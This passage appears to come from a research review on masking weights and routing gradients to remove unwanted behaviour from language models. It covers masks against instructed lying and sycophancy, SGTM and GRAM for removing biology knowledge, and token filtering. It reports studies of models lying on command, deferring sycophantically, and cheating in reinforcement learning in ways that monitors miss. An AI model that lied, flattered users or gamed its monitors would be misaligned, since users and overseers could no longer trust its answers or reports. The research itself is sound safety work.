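Human ratings showed a smaller improvement than the automated grader's scores. In a sample of 40 replies per condition, weighted to represent the test set, the raters found sexist content in 53 per cent of replies from the unedited models, 48 per cent with the prompt and 38 per cent with the mask. The grader's figures for the same replies were 55, 30 and 26 per cent. With so few replies, the differences between the human figures are not statistically significant.

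### What the two instructions separate

A contrast between orders to lie and orders to tell the truth could pick out either deception or any order to say something false. To find out which, the researchers built masks from differently worded orders and tested them on held-out lies. On average, masks from orders framed as fiction cut lying by 22.2 points, those from orders framed as honest mistakes by 18.3, and those from explicit orders to lie by 13.5. A mask from truthful paraphrases had no effect. The masks therefore seem to target obedience to orders to say something false, whatever the reason for the order.

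One of the main drawbacks of the mask against lying is that it also suppresses false statements requested for legitimate reasons. The researchers tested 150 such requests, including one for a story whose character believes something untrue. With the mask, Llama's compliance fell from 96.7 to 68.0 per cent overall, and from 98 to 54 per cent in role-play. Llama rarely refused, and usually corrected the false claim instead. The mask did not reduce lies that nobody had requested, such as those a model tells when honesty would have unwelcome consequences.

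Llama's sexism mask, built without any orders to lie, raised its honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9 to 74.7 per cent. Both masks therefore seem to partly disable a general tendency to follow orders for content the model would not otherwise produce. With the sexism mask, Llama also followed fewer harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate: 79.2 per cent, down from 95.8 per cent. There were only 24 of these instructions, so each one counts for about 4 points.

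General ability also fell. The honesty mask lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 points on Llama. On a test of following formatting instructions that a program can check, it lowered the score by 6.2 points on average, more than any alternative did. The sexism mask lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

The honesty mask carries over well to new kinds of prompt. In a separate experiment on four models, the researchers built each mask from 200 pairs in one of seven formats, such as multiple-choice questions or orders hidden in a retrieved document. With the masks, the models answered honestly 95.8 per cent of the time on the other single-turn formats, compared with 83.4 per cent with steering and 65.3 per cent without any change.

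The mask worked less reliably in conversations that already contained a false answer. It raised honesty from 21.4 to 90.3 per cent on Llama, but lowered it from 68.0 to 66.2 per cent on Phi-4-mini and from 58.4 to 51.3 per cent on Falcon3-3B. Abandoning an earlier lie may depend on different weights from refusing to tell a new one. Masks built from the model's answers instead of the instructions achieved at most a fifth of the usual gain, which suggests that the important weights act while the model processes the instructions.

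### Length, "true" answers and a faulty grader

Paired instructions hold the question constant, but they can still differ in irrelevant ways. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues dealt with three such problems.

Prompts that order a false answer are longer than their truthful counterparts, with 14 to 19 tokens for a question instead of 12. The activity measure adds up squares over all tokens, so length alone can raise it. If a channel is equally active at every token, the ratio between the two conditions is at most

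√(19.1/12.1) ≈ 1.26

This is far below the 2.7 that a channel needs for a positive contrast, so the threshold is the main safeguard against length effects. Dividing out the number of tokens changed honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 85.0 to 83.1 per cent. The sexism masks have less protection, because the researchers let r go as high as 0.9, where the threshold is only 1.11. The final values of r, 0.37 to 0.6, correspond to thresholds of 2.7 to 1.7.

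Some models tend to answer "true" when told to lie. A mask that strengthened this tendency could appear to make a model more honest. For example, a model might be honest on 40 per cent of the statements it believes and 40 per cent of those it disbelieves. If an edit made it answer "true" every time, its honesty would rise to 100 per cent on the first group and fall to 0 on the second. With equal numbers of statements in each group, its average would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. The researchers therefore rejected any setting that lowered honesty by 5 points or more on either group. They also built some masks from 12 true and 12 false statements, half of them negated, so that both answers were equally common under each instruction.

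The most serious problem was in the grading. The researchers first scored answers by searching for keywords, which favoured the mask by about 30 points, more than its whole gain on LIARS' BENCH in the final results. They do not explain the bias, but the edited models often gave blunt verdicts such as "The statement is true", which are easy to find with a keyword search, while honest answers worded differently may be missed.

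They fixed this by sending unclear answers to GPT-5.6. A later check against human raters found little bias in its scores for the mask, but it rated steering 25 points and the honesty prompt 28 points more honest than the human raters did, mostly because it accepted hedged answers. The remaining error on LIARS' BENCH therefore seems to make the mask look worse relative to the other two methods. Scoring on AI Liar still relies on keywords, so those results deserve less confidence.

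### Sycophancy as misplaced updating

Factual sycophancy occurs when a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user appears to support it, even if the user hasn't told it to agree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this is one case of a more general process, in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information in the prompt, whether from a user, a document or a search tool. Much of this updating is useful, since a model should accept a reliable correction.

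Their tests on commercial models support this view. Models adopted a false claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer also made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly seeking approval.

Models that were less likely to adopt a user's suggestion were also less likely to adopt one from a trustworthy source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and the trustworthy source's 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. For half of the questions, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong, so a low sycophancy score can partly reflect a general tendency to keep the first answer.

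#### Selecting 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues applied B-TAP to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to see whether sycophancy and useful updating share weights. The harm set for each model contained 512 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but got wrong under pressure from the user. The user suggested a wrong answer in half of the questions and doubted the right one in the rest. The pressure appeared in the original question in half of the cases and in a follow-up message in the others.

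The retain set had 256 neutral factual questions with correct answers and 256 general instructions from Alpaca. It included no claims from reliable sources or correct suggestions from users, so the search had no examples of useful updating to preserve.

B-TAP's exclusion rule protected the top 0.005 per cent of weights in each matrix. The researchers ranked the rest within each matrix by their signed scores on the sycophantic answers, then zeroed the 1,000 with the highest percentile ranks across the model. That is about one weight in 10 million, far fewer than in the B-TAP masks against harmful answers. Because the ranks are percentiles, each matrix contributes weights roughly in proportion to its size, so the mask's spread across layers shows little about where sycophancy arises.

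#### Less sycophancy and fewer corrections

The table gives the share of initially correct answers that models abandoned under pressure from the user.

| Kind of pressure | Llama, original | Llama, masked | Qwen, original | Qwen, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| New wording, new dataset | 58.7% | 41.9% | 53.8% | 29.0% |
| Pushback after an answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
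| User gives a reason | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Zeroing random weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing. The masked models mostly kept their general ability, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not simply stopped using context. Instructing Llama in the system prompt not to be overly agreeable reduced sycophancy further, to 21.8 per cent in the first test, but its MMLU score fell from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent.

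The mask did not reduce other behaviour that people call sycophancy. Overly positive feedback on a user's work, averaged over three kinds of work, rose from 49.4 to 49.9 per cent on Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 per cent on Qwen.

The mask did weaken useful updating. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. A larger shift means the claim had more influence.

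| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, masked | Qwen, original | Qwen, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 | 9.42 (−42%) |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 (−40%) | 24.97 | 15.91 (−36%) |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 (−50%) | 19.06 | 13.29 (−30%) |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 | 18.72 (−25%) |

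On Llama, the mask reduced the influence of correct claims from reliable sources more than that of false claims from users. If Llama gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent, a log-odds shift of 6.14 raises that to 82 per cent, but a shift of 2.86 raises it to only 15 per cent, so the model would keep its mistake. The mask worked better on Qwen, where it cut the influence of users' false claims by 42 per cent and that of reliable corrections by 25 per cent. The share of answers that changed after a correction also fell in nearly every condition on both models.

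#### A third of the weights in common

The researchers also ran the selection on claims from reliable sources, with none from users. This set shared 38.8 per cent of its 1,000 weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2 per cent in Qwen. Two random sets would share almost none. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave overlaps of 84.7 and 69.9 per cent respectively, roughly the highest overlap that could be expected.

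Weights selected for answering trivia questions overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1 per cent or less. That rules out general factual recall as the explanation for the weights shared by the other two sets. However, the trivia questions were open-ended, while the other two sets used multiple choice, so some shared weights may handle the choice between lettered options. The neutral multiple-choice questions in the retain set should have protected the most important of these weights. A control selected from such questions, with no claims added, would show how many remained.

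### What the harm set leaves open

Every example in the sycophancy harm set fits two descriptions of the fault. The model may give too much weight to users' unsupported claims, or it may raise the probability of any answer that someone asserts. Zeroing the weights behind either tendency makes the wrong answers in the set less likely. Because no example shows deference that should be preserved, the search does not favor zeroing only the weights behind the first, narrower tendency.

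The labels are accurate and annotators would agree on them, but they are ambiguous because deferring to a false claim combines a useful process with a misjudgement of evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a view, the model moves towards it, and the answer becomes epistemically worse as a result. The harm set records the first two and uses a wrong final answer as a proxy for the third.

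A wrong answer is a poor test of whether deference was justified. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, which is reasonable and not sycophantic. Accepting it would still be reasonable if the doctor later turned out to be mistaken. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge an update by the support available at the time, but their harm set contains only false claims.

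The fault also lies in the size of the update. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 80 per cent and the right one 20 per cent, and a source that is right nine times out of ten supports the right one. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds should move by ln 9, or about 2.2, which raises the right answer to 69 per cent. An unsupported remark from a user deserves a shift of perhaps 0.2, so the update is too large if the remark moves the log-odds by 1.8.

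A mask that halves both shifts reduces the user's influence to 0.9 and the source's to 1.1, so the user still has about 80 per cent as much influence as the source. If the model again starts at 80 to 20, the user's remark raises the favoured answer to only 38 per cent, and the model keeps its original answer. But the reliable source raises its answer to only 43 per cent, so the model also keeps its original answer when it should accept the correction. A test of sycophancy alone would count this mask as a success.

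Other attempts to find sycophantic components have a similar gap. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ablates each attention head in turn and ranks the heads by the sum of two accuracies: the model's accuracy when the user gives no opinion and its accuracy when the user gives a wrong one. This protects general accuracy, but the sum doesn't measure whether a head helps the model accept correct opinions.

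In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) switched off 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B. This stopped the model from giving in to repeated pressure, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions, but also suppressed its ability to correct a false premise in a single question. Doubling the output of 10 of these neurons raised the rate at which the model corrected false claims from 52 to 88 per cent. The neurons seem to support second-guessing in general, whether of the model's own answers or the user's claims.

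### Would justified corrections in the retain set help?

The obvious remedy is to add justified corrections to the retain set. Nobody appears to have tried this with a mask, but Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with DPO in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained four models to keep a correct answer under pressure, to correct a wrong answer when given evidence, or to do both.

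Training models only to resist pressure often made them less willing to update when they should. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often after this training, but its use of evidence also fell by about 50 points. When the training also included examples of justified updating, the model still gave in 26.4 points less often, and its use of evidence rose slightly. Across four models and four datasets, this joint training avoided a tradeoff in 9 of 16 cases, so it helps but doesn't solve the problem.

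If the harm set contains only claims from users and the retain set only claims from experts, a mask can satisfy both by making the model ignore users. The DPO results show this risk. On mathematics questions, training Llama-3.1-8B against pressure cut its use of a reference note by 18.3 points when the note stood alone, but by 53.2 points when the user presented the same note as their own view. A better retain set would include users who give good evidence, and a better harm set unsupported claims from other sources. Both should contain some true and some false claims, so that the sets differ consistently only in whether the claims are supported.

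Ma and colleagues suggest that shared components make it difficult to separate sycophancy from updating on evidence. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for giving in to pressure were also among the top 50 for using evidence. Pressure and evidence also changed the model's activations in similar directions on average. But the researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no follow-up message, so part of the similarity may just reflect the presence of a second message. A neutral follow-up would be a better baseline. When they removed the common part of the two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing sycophancy rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

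Lying and sycophancy may share components as well. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies attention heads involved in both. In a 70-billion-parameter model, replacing the outputs of 57 of these heads with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, although other interventions on the shared mechanism did affect it. Shared components are therefore not always good targets for a mask.

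Shared weights limit a mask more than they limit training. DPO can teach the model to weigh the same claim differently depending on its support, but zeroing a weight removes its contribution for every source. A retain set with justified corrections would probably exclude many of the shared weights from the mask. No one has tested whether masking the rest would be enough to reduce sycophancy, but with an overlap of a third, it could be.

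A mask's effect may depend on how well the model already distinguishes between sources. Before masking, a reliable source's false claim moved Qwen 53 per cent more than a user's did, but moved Llama only 16 per cent more. After masking, the gap grew to 69 per cent in Qwen and shrank to 7 per cent in Llama. This suggests that a mask can sharpen a distinction the model already makes but may be unable to create one, though two models provide only weak evidence.

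## Masking gradients during training when labels are missing

The masks described so far act on finished models, where unwanted behaviour may share weights with useful behaviour. Developers can instead reserve certain components before training, train the model to store the unwanted material there, and then delete those components. They set the masks by hand, so this approach needs no search or ranking.

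Developers who can label harmful text could filter it out of the training data instead of masking gradients, and with perfect labels, filtering is hard to beat. But classifiers miss some harmful text, and a filtered model learns from everything they miss. The argument for reserving components is that they can also capture much of this missed text.

### Choosing where a model learns

The general method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Training works by passing gradients backwards through the computational graph, from each node to the nodes that feed it. Gradient Routing multiplies them by a mask value α on each edge:

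gradient at v = sum over u of α × (gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

The index u runs over the nodes that receive v's output. Ordinary training has α = 1 everywhere. Setting α = 0 on an edge for a given example blocks that example's gradient along the edge without changing the model's prediction. Developers can choose different values for different training examples to control which text changes which components.

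Cloud and colleagues tested gradient masking on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers and, on selected tokens in these stories, reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories had no label, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering did. However, the loss on other stories rose, and it rose further as they masked gradients on more data.

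The effect can spread beyond the labels. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" into a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento.

A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave less clear results. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. It became selective only after repair training on web text and retraining on two biology examples, when the loss was still 0.182 higher on the hazardous biology text but only 0.032 higher on the web text.

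### Three kinds of training data

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The method reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats each training example according to its label.

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Components that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful (harm set) | Normal | Gradients of kept components set to zero | Reserved only |
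| Labelled harmless (retain set) | Reserved components set to zero | Normal | Kept only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

A text in the harm set passes through the whole model. The program computes every gradient, then discards those of the kept components. For a text in the retain set, the program switches off the reserved components before the model makes its predictions. This trains the model to work with only the kept components, which prepares it for the final step, when the program sets all the reserved parameters to zero.

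The retain set must contain no harmful text. A harmful text placed there by mistake trains the kept components while the reserved ones are off, so the reserved components cannot absorb what the model learns from it. Texts that might be harmful therefore belong in the unlabelled data.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. The gradient for an MLP's output weights comes from the layer's output and doesn't pass through the neurons' activations, so masking activation gradients still lets harmful text update those weights. It also cuts off the gradient signal to earlier layers, which disrupts training. When Shilov and colleagues tried activation-gradient masking on Wikipedia, the model's final losses were roughly those of a filtered model 20 per cent of the way through training.

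### Absorption

The unlabelled data contains harmful texts that the classifier missed, and training on these can change every component. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the reserved components still do much of the learning from these texts, an effect they call absorption. The reserved components first learn features from labelled examples that help predict harmful text in general. When the model trains on a missed example, those components are active and already predict part of it. This leaves less error to correct, so the kept components learn less.

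The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the reserved components have already raised p from 0.1 to 0.8, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Gradient masking can handle missing labels only if the reserved components are active on the unlabeled harmful examples. DEMix, an earlier method, sends each kind of text through its own module, so an unlabeled harmful example never reaches the module for harmful text. Cloud and colleagues found that this module did not absorb what the model learned from such examples, and that removing it failed to remove the harmful capability unless every harmful example had a label.

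### English and Spanish stories

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with missed labels, using Spanish as a stand-in for harmful material. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. A quarter of the English stories formed the retain set, and the rest were unlabelled. The Spanish stories formed the harm set, except for a random share that the researchers moved into the unlabelled data to imitate a classifier's misses.

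When filtering let even a few Spanish stories through, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly, which means it was learning the language. The loss dropped much more slowly with SGTM, which removed more Spanish than filtering at every non-zero rate of missed labels. When the labels missed 1 per cent of the Spanish, SGTM's final loss on Spanish almost matched that of a model that had seen none. Its loss on English was higher than the filtered model's, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80 per cent of training.

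The researchers also varied the share of English stories they wrongly placed in the harm set. SGTM's advantage over filtering in removal was largest when the labels covered 40 to 80 per cent of the Spanish data. Filtering could match SGTM only when the labels covered all of that data.

#### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues express the amount of Spanish that reached the kept components as leakage:

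leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training)

With 20 per cent of the Spanish data unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the English data and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second Spanish token count to the first, which here is 0.0067. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of labels missing.

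Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, and because the number of reserved neurons stayed at 64, their share of each MLP fell from 12.5 to 3.1 per cent.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting components can make the probabilities of Spanish words far too low, which a simple correction to the token scores would fix. Shilov and colleagues applied such a correction in their other experiments but not in this one, so some of the model's apparent lack of Spanish ability may be superficial.

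#### Where the updates went

To get direct evidence of absorption, the researchers ran test stories through a model trained with perfect labels, with all masks off. They measured each group's gradient size relative to its parameter size. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved components, and English stories mainly updated the kept ones. The reserved components also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

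The kept components, however, received updates of similar size from both languages. The measurements therefore show that Spanish affects the reserved components, but not that it leaves the kept components unaffected. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, matters as well as their size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did not find a strong separation in gradient size in exploratory experiments with a related method. The low leakage is stronger evidence that missed examples do little harm than the gradient measurements are for the explanation of why.

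### Biology in Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest, and biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Many articles on other topics, such as medicine, also contain biology, so the labels were imperfect even without artificial errors. In each layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

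The experiment compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. This figure should be high for biology, which the methods target, and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related topics | General topics |
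|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. At any given loss on other topics, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than the models trained with either filter. The filtered models did better on general topics because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Shilov and colleagues estimated that SGTM's weaker performance on general topics was equivalent to losing 6 per cent of training compute in their main summary, and 5 per cent in the detailed analysis. Results were similar when they targeted articles on the military and warfare instead.

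The same classifier labelled the training and test articles, so the results would not show whether the model had learned biology that the classifier consistently mislabels as another topic.

Even before the deletion, the SGTM model had not learned much of the biology, probably because the reserved components were too small. Ordinary training reaches the same loss on biology with 15 per cent of the computation. With more reserved neurons and looser masks, the full model learned biology much better, at 70 per cent of the computation, but removal became less complete, at 88 per cent, which is worse than the weak filter. Developers who want a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else would face this tradeoff between learning biology well and removing it completely.

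### How quickly the knowledge returns

The researchers retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model does. For comparison, they used RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted material.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
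| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to recover biology knowledge, but no longer than the strictly filtered model. It also started with slightly worse general performance, which could have slowed its recovery. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early to match SGTM's general loss, the SGTM model recovered at about the same time as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was only superficially suppressed.

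SGTM therefore improves on filtering mainly by tolerating missed labels and keeping related knowledge, and much less by resisting relearning. Both methods resist relearning far better than pruning did in the chat models that recovered some harmful behaviour from 30 examples, although those models had fully learned the material before pruning.

### Larger and already trained models

The SGTM models are tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a similar method, GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). GRAM gives each sensitive subject its own small module. In a model with 800 million parameters, they removed half of the labels and trained every module on the unlabelled text. After they deleted the modules for virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects, the model predicted text on those subjects only as well as an ordinary model did after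 60 per cent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 per cent.

GRAM also worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but those runs used complete labels, so they do not show whether absorption improves with model size. Roland and colleagues say that absorption still needs to be investigated directly as an explanation.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted gradient masking to already trained mixture-of-experts models. They copy the experts that hazardous text activates most relative to general text, then continue training so that the copies are the only experts hazardous text updates. They then delete the copies and use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

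The approach lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised accuracy on the hazardous biology test from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, compared with 44.1 to 78.3 per cent for the best competing method. This makes the approach much more practical, but the main results do not cover missing labels.

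### Filtering tokens and training against harmful text

The filters in the Wikipedia experiment removed whole articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but training ignores its loss on them, which amounts to masking gradients by token instead of by model component. The other version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

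To study label noise, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. If they flipped a tenth of its labels, the error rate would be

1 − (0.89 × 0.9) − (0.11 × 0.1) = 0.188

The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less effect. This fits the bilingual results, where a few missed stories caused most of the drop in filtering's effectiveness.

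They addressed this by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it caught nearly all the medical tokens, along with many harmless ones. Large enough models could still learn general skills from the remaining text, though their general loss rose. Developers with a poor classifier could therefore use this method instead of reserving components. Neither study compares SGTM with token filtering, which works better than article filtering, so SGTM's advantage over article filters may not extend to token filters.

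In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out unwanted text and trained the model against it. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent had ruined GPT-2 when researchers applied it after training had finished, but Glarou and Jaggi applied it during ordinary training. At about 1 billion parameters, the general loss was only 0.01 higher than without filtering.

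Recovering the lost medical knowledge took 2.09 million tokens of retraining, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone, 0.15 million with RMU added and 0.23 million after token filtering. The 2.09 million tokens are about twenty times the figure for filtering alone, but only 0.01 per cent of the original training. These counts cannot be compared with SGTM's 92 million because the two tests differ in difficulty. Undoing filtering alone took 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, compared with 0.10 million here.

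DETER has no reserved components to capture missed examples. The model trains normally on any medical document the classifier misses, and gradient ascent on the flagged documents can counteract this only if its effects spread beyond them. When a harmless document gets a high medical score, the model loses it as training data and also learns to predict similar text badly. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier or compare DETER with SGTM.

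### Missed labels and systematically wrong ones

In the bilingual experiment, the missed Spanish stories were a random sample, so they used the same words and grammar as the labelled ones. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. A toxicity classifier might catch slurs but miss contempt expressed politely. The reserved components would then learn to predict slurs, but this would help little in predicting polite contempt, so the kept components would still learn to predict it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

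Ward and colleagues studied missing labels in reinforcement learning, using monitors that never caught certain kinds of cheating. Deleting the reserved components removed most of the uncaught cheating as well. But in their largest reinforcement learning experiment, the uncaught kinds had never emerged during training, so there was little for absorption to act on. They warn that removal can fail when what the model learns from caught cases does not carry over to uncaught ones.

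Absorption may make false alarms worse. Suppose a classifier flags a sixth of the harmless text in some dialect as toxic. A model trained on the filtered data still learns the dialect from the other five-sixths. With SGTM, the reserved components learn to predict the dialect from the flagged text, and may then absorb part of the unflagged text too. Deleting them would then remove more of the dialect than the classifier had flagged. The spread from California to Oregon and Texas shows that this is possible, but the SGTM experiments did not test it because their false alarms were random English stories.

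As with masks on finished models, the best protection is probably a retain set with plenty of reliably labelled text in the dialect, because absorption cannot divert what the kept components learn from that text.

### From knowledge to toxic style and harmful compliance

Spanish and biology are favourable cases because, unlike toxic language, they have vocabularies of their own. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model trained without medical tokens can identify them because they are unfamiliar, but a model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the words in it.

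Reserved components would therefore have to store how people combine familiar words into abuse, while the kept components learned other uses of the same words. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Success with a foreign language is little evidence of how entangled toxicity is with that knowledge.

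Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the information that training left out. For toxicity, a few insults in the prompt might be enough.

Harmful compliance is even harder to target because it draws on knowledge that the model also needs for legitimate work, and because whether the model agrees to help depends largely on later chat training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates.

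Removing the material may also limit how precisely developers can control what the model does with it. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model and rarely refused other questions. But filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model can refuse every question on a topic without making such distinctions, but to moderate content it must be able to tell a threat from a joke or a quotation.
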